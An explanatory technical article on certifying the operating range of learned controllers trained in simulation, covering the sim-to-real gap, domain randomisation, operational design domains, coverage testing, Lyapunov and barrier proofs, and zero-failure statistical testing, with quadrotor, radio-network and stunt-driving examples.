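# Certifying the operating range of learned controllers trained in simulation

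## Learned controllers, simulators and what a certified operating range says

A controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it to keep it behaving as its owner wants. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, turns the boiler on or off, and reads the temperature again as the room warms or cools. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. A learned controller, also called a policy, turns measurements into actions using a trained function, usually a neural network. Engineers commonly train the controller and do most of the testing in a simulator before using it on a robot, a vehicle or a radio network. To certify its operating range is to state the conditions in which it meets its requirement, and to support that statement with evidence an outsider can check. Nearly every difficulty in certification arises because the statement is about the real system,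 while most of the available evidence comes from the simulator.

### A quadrotor and a radio network

In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023) trained a neural network to control the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors). The network takes in the aircraft's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, along with its own recent commands, and outputs a target speed for each of the four motors. Its task is to return the aircraft to a set point and keep it there.

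The controller was trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The reward was lower when the system was further from its set point, wrongly oriented, moving faster or using its motors heavily. A constant bonus for every step ensured that crashing early to avoid these penalties would not increase the total.

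An untrained network crashes repeatedly, but in a simulator the crashes damage no hardware. Simulation is also faster than real flight. Eschmann and colleagues needed about 300,000 steps to train their controller, equivalent to some 50 minutes of flight at 100 steps a second, and a laptop completed them in 18 seconds. At full speed on a laptop's graphics chip, their simulator produced about five months of flight per second.

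Radio networks are a very different case. A phone connects to the network through a base station, which serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that one transmitter covers on one frequency band. The base stations and their control software make up the radio access network, or RAN. Open RAN is a set of industry specifications that let independent developers write control programs for the RAN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorts these programs by speed. An xApp runs a loop of between 10 milliseconds and one second, while an rApp runs slower loops and often sends guidance to xApps. Operators judge the outcome by key performance indicators (KPIs) such as throughput, dropped calls or energy used.

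At night, many cells in a mobile network carry little traffic but still draw power. A controller can switch such a cell off and move its users to another cell that covers the same area. If it underestimates the load, those users get slow service until the cell comes back on. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller of this kind, built from a month of a European operator's records covering 70 5G cells at 24 sites. Every 15 minutes, the controller uses the last two and a half hours of load on a 5G cell and its 4G neighbours to estimate the probability that the 5G cell must stay on. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, the controller switches the cell off.

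They fitted that network to labelled examples and tested it on recorded data, so it is a learned controller that does not use reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning controller needs an environment that responds to its actions. *Enabling Deep Reinforcement Learning Research for Energy Saving in Open RAN* (2026) describes a simulated one, in which each action turns a cell on or off and the reward depends on throughput, energy and a penalty for waking a cell. Systems differ in which program makes the decisions. In *ONDT* (2026), an rApp switches cells off based on recent load and switches them on again when user throughput breaks the limit. In *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026), an xApp makes local decisions, guided by an rApp that uses network-wide KPIs.

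One reason to train a network controller in simulation is that an untrained one could disrupt service to customers. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, give two more: many copies of the environment can run in parallel, and engineers can stage situations that rarely occur in a live network.

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a controller does in the simulator and what it does on the real system under the same nominal conditions. Some of the gap comes from wrong parameters. For example, the add-on circuit boards that the Crazyflie carried in *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning* (2024) weigh 6 to 8 grams each, so a simulator set to the bare aircraft's 27 grams is off by about a quarter. The gap also comes from missing physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout,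 Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators rarely model a battery. A real battery's voltage sags under load and with age, which lowers the maximum thrust the motors can produce.

Motor lag and command latency are usually the largest unmodelled effects on small quadrotors, according to the documentation of the simulator *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026). A Crazyflie motor takes roughly 0.15 seconds to cover 63% of a commanded change in speed, while the controller issues around a hundred or more commands a second. Many simulators also add random sensor error of a fixed size, whereas a real depth camera's errors vary with range and its readings drop out at the edges of objects. Other agents may also behave differently in reality than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people tend to follow preset patterns of motion, and that a controller may learn to exploit reactions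 that real people do not have. On a radio network, the other agents include subscribers and any other xApps sharing the base station.

Training can make all this worse, because an optimiser favours behaviour that earns high simulated reward, even when that reward comes from errors in the simulator. The simulated score can therefore overstate how well the controller will perform in reality.

The literature uses "gap" for several quantities, and the one a certifier has to measure is the performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between one controller's expected scores in the simulated and real environments, and they separate it from the reality gap, a distance between the environments themselves. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) defines the sim-to-real gap as the best score any controller could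 reach on the real system minus the score the trained controller gets there. Because that definition does not include the simulated score, a proof that this gap is small leaves open whether a result from simulated testing will hold on the real system.

### Domain randomisation

The most common remedy is domain randomisation. Before each training episode, the program draws the simulator's parameters (such as mass, drag and delay) at random from ranges the engineer has chosen. It trains one controller to maximise the average reward over all the draws. The engineer hopes that the real system falls within these ranges. A controller with memory can do better, because its recent experience contains information about which variant it is flying. Chen and colleagues treat that memory as essential to their results.

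Varying the simulator's parameters during training often produces controllers that work on real hardware. The drone-racing controllers in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained with thrust, drag and inertia varied by 10%, mass varied by 5%, and a delay of up to 40 milliseconds, then flew on real hardware without retraining. This variation is not always needed. Eschmann and colleagues did without it, though they added random forces and sensor noise during training.

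Domain randomisation alone, however, provides no basis for a certificate. Chen and colleagues proved several theoretical bounds, but they assumed that one of the simulators in the randomised set is the real system and that states and actions are finite, whereas motor speeds vary continuously. Even if the set does include the real system, the bound for uniform sampling grows as N³ log N in the number N of candidate simulators, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) reports that with many parameters, uniform sampling has an exponentially small chance of drawing a model close to the real one.

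The experimental evidence is more direct. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, trained controllers for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, with a budget on the expected total of a safety cost. The controllers trained by ordinary domain randomisation kept within the budget in simulation and far exceeded it on both real machines. The same paper gives a bound that explains how this can happen:

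real cost ≤ average cost over the simulators + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later costs count less, L limits how sharply future cost can change with the state, and the distance is averaged over the states and actions the controller visits in simulation. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Meeting the budget in simulation controls only the first term.

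Nobody can compute the second term without data from the real system, so As and colleagues use a proxy. They feed the same state and action to several randomised simulators, measure how far the predicted next states disagree, and penalise the controller for the disagreement during training. Controllers trained this way stayed within budget on both machines. That is a real improvement in practice, but the theorem requires the mismatch to be bounded and the penalty to be large enough to cover it. Disagreement among the simulators reflects only what varies between them, so if they all leave out the battery, an aircraft's nearly flat battery adds nothing to the penalty.

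### Two meanings of "beyond the training conditions"

Suppose a Crazyflie controller was trained with the mass varied by 5%, and someone then attaches an 8-gram board. The aircraft is now about 30% overweight, well outside the training range. Simulated testing can still help because mass is a parameter in the simulator. An engineer can set it to 35 grams and run ten thousand flights to measure how well the controller performs, though the results are subject to any sim-to-real gap at that mass.

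A flat battery can't be simulated if the simulator doesn't model the battery, so ten thousand more simulated flights will produce no evidence about it. Only measurements on real aircraft can. Which faults can be simulated depends on the simulator. For example, one of the Crazyflies in *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning* had a defective motor, which a model with a separate strength for each motor could represent but a model with one shared strength could not.

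Published experiments do not always distinguish between these two questions. *GzDRL* (2026) presents a quadrotor balancing a pendulum as a test of randomisation for sim-to-real transfer. Over 1,000 episodes with parameters varied by up to 10%, the controller trained on varied parameters earned an average reward of 643, against 440 for one trained on fixed parameters. Both training and testing took place in the simulator, so the result measures tolerance to varied parameters, not performance on the real aircraft. Li and colleagues showed a radio controller losing reward when it moved to a "real" network, but that network was the simulator with random noise added to the traffic. Both results are decent evidence about questions like the 35-gram one, but they provide no evidence about the flat battery.

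### The parts of a certificate

A certificate for the quadrotor might read, with invented numbers: "With a payload of up to 8 grams and wind of up to 2 metres a second, the aircraft stays within 20 centimetres of its set point for one minute in at least 99% of flights. This holds with 95% confidence, provided that the motors are undamaged and flights in service resemble the test flights." The payload and wind limits are the conditions; regulators call a system's intended set of conditions its operational design domain. The property is staying within 20 centimetres of the set point for one minute. The proviso contains the assumptions, which cause most of the problems.

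The 1% is the violation probability, the largest failure rate the certificate allows, and the 95% is the confidence level of the test. If the true failure rate is ε, the probability that n independent flights all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 flights without a failure support the claim, because a controller with a true failure rate above 1% would achieve this less than 5% of the time.

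Small numbers of real trials support much weaker claims. As and colleagues tested each of their trained controllers ten times on the four-legged robot, and none of those trained with the disagreement penalty fell. For any single controller, ten trials without a fall show with 95% confidence only that it falls less than about 26% of the time. A simulator can run 299 or even 299,000 trials in moments, but the resulting certificate applies only to the simulator until someone measures the gap between simulation and reality.

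### Every point or on average

"All but 1% of flights" is a guarantee on average over a distribution of conditions. A controller can meet it by failing in one flight out of a hundred in all conditions, or by always failing in a particular crosswind that makes up 1% of the test flights. The second controller is useless where that wind is common. A guarantee for every point of the range rules this out, because it limits the failure rate separately at each combination of payload and wind. It is also much harder to get, because payload and wind vary continuously and any finite test leaves gaps between the tested points. Covering those gaps requires a further argument, such as a proof that performance cannot change abruptly between nearby points.

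Most training methods optimise average performance. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that domain randomisation does this, and argues that the average can be the wrong target where safety or regulation demands good performance in conditions that contribute little to that average. The usual methods for training under constraints offer even weaker assurance. Lu and colleagues note that a common family of them meets its limits only in expectation, and only after training has converged.

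An average guarantee also stops holding when the mix of conditions changes. Reiss and colleagues used one week of data to set their switch-off thresholds, aiming to keep wrong switch-offs under a limit of 3, 5 or 10% of the occasions when the cell should have stayed on. In the following week, on the same 70 cells, the controller exceeded the limit in several of the settings they tried. Reiss and colleagues attributed these small overshoots to shifting patterns of use that two weeks of training data had not covered. An every-point guarantee would still hold after such a shift if the new conditions stayed inside the range, because it does not depend on how often each condition occurs.

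## Stating which conditions the range covers

Before anyone can test a controller across its range, someone has to state that range by choosing the quantities that matter and setting limits on them. Testers must also show that their tests reached every part of the region inside those limits, which takes far more testing as the number of quantities grows.

### The system's domain and the learned component's domain

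In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two sets of conditions. The operational domain (OD) contains the conditions in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies, in finer detail, the conditions in which its learned component should work. An applicant for approval first defines the OD, with its limits and assumptions, then defines the ODD's parameters and traces them to any counterparts in the OD. Specialists in the system and in the learned component check whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete.

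For the Crazyflie, the OD might list payload, wind and the size of the room. The network's only inputs are the aircraft's position and motion and the network's own recent commands, not the payload, so its ODD also needs parameters such as sensor error and the delay before the motors respond. For a camera, EASA's examples of such parameters are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

The ODD can be smaller than the OD if the network meets its requirements in only part of the OD. The rest of the system then has to handle the remaining conditions. For a few parameters, the ODD can be larger than the OD, because a wider range may improve the network's performance.

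EASA's Issue 02, which is not definitive guidance, covers only supervised and unsupervised learning with a model that stays frozen after approval. It therefore excludes a quadrotor controller trained by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals.

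### Parameters and limits

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA offers only limited guidance on deriving the ODD from the OD. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) supplies part of the method. It defines an ODD as the portion of the OD that engineers allocate to one layer of the system, and describes it by the data the component will encounter there.

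The parameters that define the operating range fall into three groups. Environmental parameters are conditions outside the machine, such as temperature, wind and rain. Operational parameters describe what the machine is doing, such as its altitude, speed and angles. System health parameters specify how much wear or failure the controller has to tolerate, such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Each parameter has a range of permitted values and, where relevant, the frequency with which those values occur. The frequencies are necessary only for an average-case guarantee.

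The ranges together define a box, but the ODD is often a smaller region inside it. A Crazyflie with the heaviest payload and the lowest permitted battery voltage may be unable to take off, so the payload limit should fall as the voltage falls. Kaakai and colleagues call such an excluded combination an infeasible corner case. Corners and edges that remain in the ODD need separate tests, because the controller has to work there too.

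One worked example is a learned component for take-off. Its operational design domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. In the example, there is too little data on take-offs from below sea level to train a model, so the model's range starts at sea level. Another part of the component has to handle take-offs from lower elevations.

### Covering the range cell by cell

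To check that data fill the operating range, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals, or cell. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of intervals, so two parameters with five intervals each make 25 cells, but ten such parameters make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625.

At full speed, Eschmann and colleagues' simulator could run a one-minute test flight for all of those cells in a total of less than a minute. The same tests on a real aircraft would take more than 18 years of continuous flying. With twenty parameters, even the simulator would need about 14 years.

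Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method for reducing the number of cells:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow, provided the merger hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and separate dependencies that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data.
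3. Use the dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. Engineers may also remove very unlikely combinations if the certifying authority agrees.
4. Cut the ranges into intervals, with finer intervals where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. Check that the tests put at least one data point in every remaining cell. Each empty cell becomes a new test to run.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. Its state has five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, each aircraft's climb rate, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals gives 55,296,000 cells. The list was already short, so they skipped the merging step.

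One of their physical constraints links height to time. A near-collision requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other in height. In the test scenarios the other aircraft flies level, while one's own can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. With *t* minutes left, the largest height difference that can still lead to a conflict is

h_max = min(1,500 feet, 100 feet + 3,200 feet per minute × *t*)

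where 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD. With six seconds left, this comes to 420 feet, and the cells above that drop out. Beyond about 26 seconds the whole height range stays in. A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

These two constraints removed 60% of the cells they were applied to, reducing 192,000 to 76,416. Stefani and colleagues had already cut the total from 55,296,000 to 192,000 by giving the previous advice and the other aircraft's climb rate a single interval each. The existing simulation data, 1.97 million rows, reached 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells, or 2.62%.

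Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety depends on assumptions that a certificate would have to state. Because they fixed the other aircraft's climb rate, a set of tests could reach 100% coverage without including any encounter in which the other aircraft climbs. The second constraint is also doubtful, because it assumes the current climb rate won't change. An aircraft 200 feet below another and slowly descending, with 40 seconds to go, is moving away from danger. But if the controller wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft has ample time to close the gap, so the tests should include that case.

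Full coverage is also no evidence that the controller performs well, because one data point fills a cell whether the controller succeeds or fails there. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### A stunt-driving controller outside its training conditions

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, based their list of parameters on the ways a J-turn can physically fail, rather than on the parameters the simulator already varied in training. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards.

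The G-Maneuver controller follows a schedule of five phases, each with a fixed command, and training tunes the schedule using the results of repeated trials. The two most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change in heading at which it begins to counter-steer. Its developers trained it on dry asphalt from one starting state, with a score that combined final heading, collisions and jerk. They reported a success rate of 90.11% under those conditions.

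Chandra Shekar and colleagues listed four failure modes: turning too little or too far, exceeding the tyres' grip, rotating uncontrollably and rolling too much. For each, they asked what would cause it, which measurement would reveal it, which control decision would bring it about, and which conditions would make that decision more likely. Test parameters follow from the answers. For example, the total force from a tyre cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre, so a slippery road reduces the force available for braking and steering combined. Friction therefore belongs in the test, even though it was constant during training.

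The tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, covered four kinds of weather, four waiting times between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre, four speed thresholds and three heading thresholds. They also covered two times of day and three lengths of time for which the run continued after the manoeuvre. Neither of these last two conditions should affect the manoeuvre, so varying them checked the set-up. Each of the 1,152 combinations was run once.

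A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a half-turn while the controller was active, and if rotation and sliding had nearly stopped during the last half-second. The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7% of the total) and had also settled in 195 of those (16.9% of the total). The 90.11% figure from training conditions used the same 10-degree tolerance, so the extra requirement to settle explains little of the drop. In most of the failed trials (666), the car turned too little. It turned too far in 271, and in the remaining 20 it completed the turn but had not settled.

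| Condition | Trials accepted |
|---|---|
| Start 0.5 seconds after placement | 0% |
| Start 2.5 to 6.5 seconds after placement | 17.0–27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy (friction 0.9) | 20.1% |
| Rain (friction 0.6) | 22.6% |
| Fog (friction 0.85) | 4.9% |
| Speed threshold 6 m/s | 43.8% with the 75° heading threshold, otherwise 0% |
| Speed threshold 10 m/s | 37.5–56.2%, depending on the heading threshold |
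| Speed threshold 14 or 18 m/s | 0–12.5%, depending on the heading threshold |

The time of day and the length of the run made almost no difference, which supports the set-up. The 16.9% is still a poor estimate of how often the trained controller would succeed on a road. The two thresholds are the controller's own settings, so changing them tests altered versions of it, and half of the twelve threshold combinations never passed. At the best combination, 54 of 96 trials passed. A quarter of those 96 started after only 0.5 seconds, when every trial failed, so the other 72 had a pass rate of 75%, which is much closer to 90.11%.

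The 0.5-second failures may reflect the simulator more than real driving. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. A real car's suspension can also be unsettled at the start of a manoeuvre, but not for that reason.

The thresholds also interacted. Starting to counter-steer later helped at 10 metres a second but prevented the car from completing the turn at 6. Tests that changed one threshold at a time would miss this. A coverage measure that only checks whether each level of each parameter appears at least once would also miss it, because four well-chosen trials out of the 1,152 would satisfy that measure.

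Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried a search that needs fewer trials. It starts at the extremes of the ranges, then looks for the boundary between passes and failures. It took 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes. The 14 it missed lay in two small pockets where the controller occasionally worked. Missing passes only makes the certified range smaller than it could be, but this kind of search could also miss an isolated pocket of failures.

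The choice of pass criterion mattered as much as the choice of conditions. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted rotation after the controller had finished. By that score, the best combination was the 18 m/s speed threshold with the 105-degree heading threshold, which had a pass rate of 54.2%. No trial with that combination passed the stricter test, because the controller typically finished at 158 degrees and the car coasted through the rest of the turn.

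The only evidence from a real car is two J-turns at about 6 metres a second in an empty car park, which turned it 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within tolerance. The simulated and real forces agreed much less well. Simulated cars reached about 4.9 g of sideways acceleration, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt, yet rolled only about a tenth as far as the real one. Grip and roll were two of the four failure modes, so the simulated result that rain did no harm deserves little weight.

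### Draft ranges for the quadrotor and the radio network

The draft ranges below are for the Crazyflie and for a cell-switching controller like that of Reiss and colleagues. They use the groups from Kaakai and colleagues, and their limits are invented.

| Group | Quadrotor | Cell switching |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Wind up to 2 m/s | Load on the 5G cell below 20% of capacity; no more than 10% of users arriving from other areas within 15 minutes |
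| Operational | Payload up to 8 grams; speed up to 1 m/s | At least two 4G neighbours covering the same area, both switched on and below 50% load |
| System health | Battery between 3.7 and 4.2 volts at rest; motors and propellers undamaged | No missing load readings; no neighbour with a fault; antenna settings unchanged since testing |

The limits for the quadrotor are fairly easy to set and enforce. An engineer can weigh the payload, measure the wind and read the voltage. A full charge sets an upper limit on the voltage, and the pilot can decline to take off if any reading is outside its range.

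Traffic is harder to describe because its history across several cells matters. If the controller of Reiss and colleagues takes a reading every 15 minutes over its two-and-a-half-hour window, one 5G cell and its three neighbours give 40 numbers. Dividing each number into five levels gives about 9 × 10²⁷ combinations. An engineer could replace the history with an average, but users arriving steadily and a trainload arriving at once can produce the same average. A range of 0 to 100% of capacity would be simple to write but would not exclude any traffic pattern.

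Unlike battery charge, user movement has no natural maximum, and it changes with timetables, roadworks and football matches. An operator cannot refuse service to subscribers who move in an untested pattern. The shift in use that pushed Reiss and colleagues' controller past some of its limits happened within a week.

For the radio network, the range also has to state which controllers run on the neighbouring cells and with what settings, because those cells respond to what the controller does. Switching a cell off raises a neighbour's load, which the controller then uses in its next decision. A second controller may switch off a neighbouring cell at the same moment. A quadrotor's operating conditions depend less on its controller. Its commands do not change the wind, and although battery voltage falls when the motors work harder, it stays within known limits and involves only one aircraft.

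One practical answer is to restrict the range to conditions the operator can measure and to keep the cell on whenever those conditions are not met. The draft does this by requiring two neighbouring cells with spare capacity. The operator saves less energy as a result, and a monitor has to check the conditions while the network is running. The limit on arriving users remains weak because the cell may already be off by the time the operator can count them.

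### When a decisive parameter is missing

Suppose the quadrotor's range listed payload and wind but left out battery voltage, and engineers flew every test with a freshly charged battery. They could fill every cell and record no failures. A later flight with a 5-gram payload, little wind and a nearly flat battery would lie inside the certified range, but the aircraft might still drop. A monitor that checked only payload and wind would not detect the problem. More tests with fresh batteries would raise the stated confidence without making that flight safer.

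Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside the range as written but would lie outside it if the range included another parameter. They also describe the opposite error, where a missing parameter makes acceptable data look like outliers. A 12-gram payload might be safe with a full battery and unsafe with a weak one. A range that ignores voltage has to either exclude that payload or permit it even when the battery is weak. Their take-off example has a similar gap, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the range was supposed to include them, the omission may not be noticed until the system is in service.

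Engineers can also blame the wrong condition when a parameter is missing. In the stunt-driving tests, fog had by far the lowest acceptance of any weather, but the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at 0.49 metres a second when the manoeuvre began, and initial speed was not one of the six test parameters. A range that excluded fog on this evidence might rule out harmless weather and still permit the rolling start that caused the failures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of fog from that of initial speed.

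Engineers can look for missing parameters by repeating tests within one cell. If real flights with the same payload and wind sometimes succeed easily and sometimes fail, something else probably differs between them. Tests in a simulator without a battery model can't show that battery voltage should be on the list.

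## Certifying a region inside the simulator

Engineers can show that a controller works across a region of simulated conditions in two ways. They can prove that it works from every starting point in the region, or they can run randomly chosen scenarios and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. A proof requires explicit equations for the system's dynamics, while random testing requires only a working simulator. However, the guarantee from random testing applies to the average over scenarios, not to each one.

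### Proofs that cover every point

A proof has to treat the controller and the machine as one system. Let x be the machine's state, which for a quadrotor means its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The controller π turns x into a command, and the model f gives the state one step later:

next state = f(x, π(x)) = g(x)

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, like stored energy, that is zero at the set point and positive everywhere else. From any state x other than the set point, V falls at the next step, so V(g(x)) < V(x), where g(x) is the next state. For example, if a controller cuts a position error by 10% at each step, the squared error is a Lyapunov function because it falls by 19%. To certify a region, engineers choose a level c and prove that V falls at every state where V(x) ≤ c, apart from the set point. A system that starts in that region can't leave,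 because V would have to rise, and the system converges to the set point.

A barrier certificate proves that the system never enters an unsafe state, whether or not it settles. It is a function B that is zero or less at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Engineers prove that if B is zero or less now, it will be zero or less after the next step, so B never becomes positive and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

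Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, repeats this from that set, and checks whether any of the sets includes an unsafe state. To avoid missing any state, the tool makes each set slightly too large, and the excess builds up. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that this limits the guarantees in practice to a few seconds at most, which is little use for a flight of several hours. The method also needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that the most precise versions scale worst.

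Mitsch proposes a different way to guarantee safety without a time limit. Engineers first specify which commands are acceptable in each state, and use a theorem prover to show that any controller that issues only those commands keeps the machine safe indefinitely. A separate tool then checks that the neural network always issues acceptable commands. The guarantee requires a model of the machine, because whether a command is safe depends on how the machine responds.

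A region contains infinitely many points, so a tool has to check them in groups. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one widely used tool does this. Engineers write the condition as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For a Lyapunov function V, F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)). The tool finds a linear function that lies below F throughout the box. A linear function has its lowest value at a corner of the box, so that value is easy to calculate. If it is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the tool splits the box and tries again, because linear functions follow F more closely over smaller boxes. A graphics chip can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. F is zero at the set point, so the tool has to allow a small tolerance there.

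All of this requires f to be a formula made of operations that the tool can bound, and few full simulators have that form. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small neural network trained to imitate the dynamics of a two-dimensional quadrotor. A proof then covers every point of the chosen region, but only for the network's approximation of the dynamics. The controllers in such benchmarks also tend to be small. Among the nine standard problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026), one controller has two hidden layers of 25 units each, and another has three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 20 units.

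### Random testing and the zero-failure rule

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system fails by running an executable model of it many times with random inputs. The engineer must supply a simulator, a probability distribution over scenarios and a rule for what counts as a failure, but doesn't need to know the equations inside the simulator or the structure of the controller.

That makes the method easy to apply to existing controllers. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) tested 25 published controllers for simulated walking robots, with a violation probability of 1% and a confidence of 99%, and only six passed. A controller failed if its robot entered an unsafe state, such as a fall.

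The 299 failure-free flights that support a 1% limit at 95% confidence are one case of a general rule. Let e be the violation probability, and d the largest acceptable chance of passing a controller that exceeds it. Such a controller gets through N independent runs with probability less than (1 − e)^N, so the engineer chooses N to satisfy

(1 − e)^N ≤ d, or equivalently N ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e)

If all N runs succeed, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − d that the violation probability is at most e. For e = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the formula gives 6.908 / 0.01005 = 687.3, so the test needs 688 runs.

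| Violation probability (e) | Confidence (1 − d) | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 688 |
| 1% | 99.9999% | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of runs, but certifying a violation probability ten times lower takes about ten times as many. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 688 runs support the same claim for two parameters or for twenty, whereas checking a range cell by cell takes millions of tests once there are ten parameters. The claim is weaker than one from a cell-by-cell check, though, because it concerns the whole range on average and not each cell.

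The 99.9% describes the test. The probability that a passing controller is good may differ, because it also depends on what fraction of the controllers tested were bad.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, found that many tools use statistical methods that are wrong more often than their stated error rate. One is the textbook Wald interval, which estimates error from the variation in the results. If no run fails, the results don't vary, so the interval contains only zero, even after just ten runs. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose one-sided form gives the zero-failure rule when no run fails. They also describe an older bound, due to Okamoto, that is valid but requires more runs than necessary. With this bound, estimating a failure rate to within one percentage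 point at 99.9% confidence takes 38,005 runs.

A test can also allow some failures, if the engineer fixes the number in advance. Allowing one failure raises the 688 runs to 920. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a simple formula that is always sufficient for m allowed failures:

N ≥ (m + ln(1/d) + √(2m ln(1/d))) / e

### Testing again after a failure

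When a controller fails, engineers usually retrain it and test it again, and each new test is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. With e and d both at 1%, ten rounds of testing slightly substandard controllers have up to a 9.6% chance of passing at least one, even if each round uses fresh random scenarios. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that reusing the same confidence level in repeated checks is incorrect in general. Checking after every run and stopping as soon as the result looks good enough has the same flaw.

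Alamo and colleagues solve this by making the test slightly longer each round. For instance, an engineer can allow an error of d/(k(k + 1)) in round k, because these amounts add up to no more than d over any number of rounds. With e and d at 1%, the first round takes 528 runs and the tenth takes 926, compared with 459 for a single test.

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci alternate between training and testing until a controller passes, but their proof of correctness considers only the last test. Their method seems safer than the proof shows, because they report that each successful check took well over 1,000 consecutive runs. At 1,000 runs, a controller that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.0043% chance of passing, so about 230 rounds would keep the total chance of passing such a controller within 1%. A certificate produced this way should state the number of rounds, including those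 the controller failed.

### Growing a verified region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, use this cycle of training and testing to find how large a region a controller can handle. They tried it on two machines. The first is a cartpole, a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole, with four state variables. The second is a quadrotor with twelve, whose controller sets the thrust of each rotor 50 times a second. A run fails if the machine breaks any of its limits on position, angle or speed, or if its total reward falls below a stated minimum. The method has five steps:

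1. Start with a region that has a proof. Approximate the machine by a linear model, and solve for a linear controller and a Lyapunov function together. The states where V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the set point.
2. Train a neural network on a set of representative scenarios from the ellipsoid, using an evolution strategy. This changes the network's weights at random in pairs of opposite changes, simulates each altered network, and moves the weights in the directions that scored better. It concentrates on the scenarios where the current network does worst.
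3. Draw new starting states uniformly from the ellipsoid and check the controller on them, with a violation probability of 1% and 99% confidence.
4. If any run fails, add its scenario to the training set, retrain and repeat the whole check.
5. When the controller passes, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and return to training. If no controller passes on the larger region, restore the previous one and stop stretching that axis. Continue until no axis can grow.

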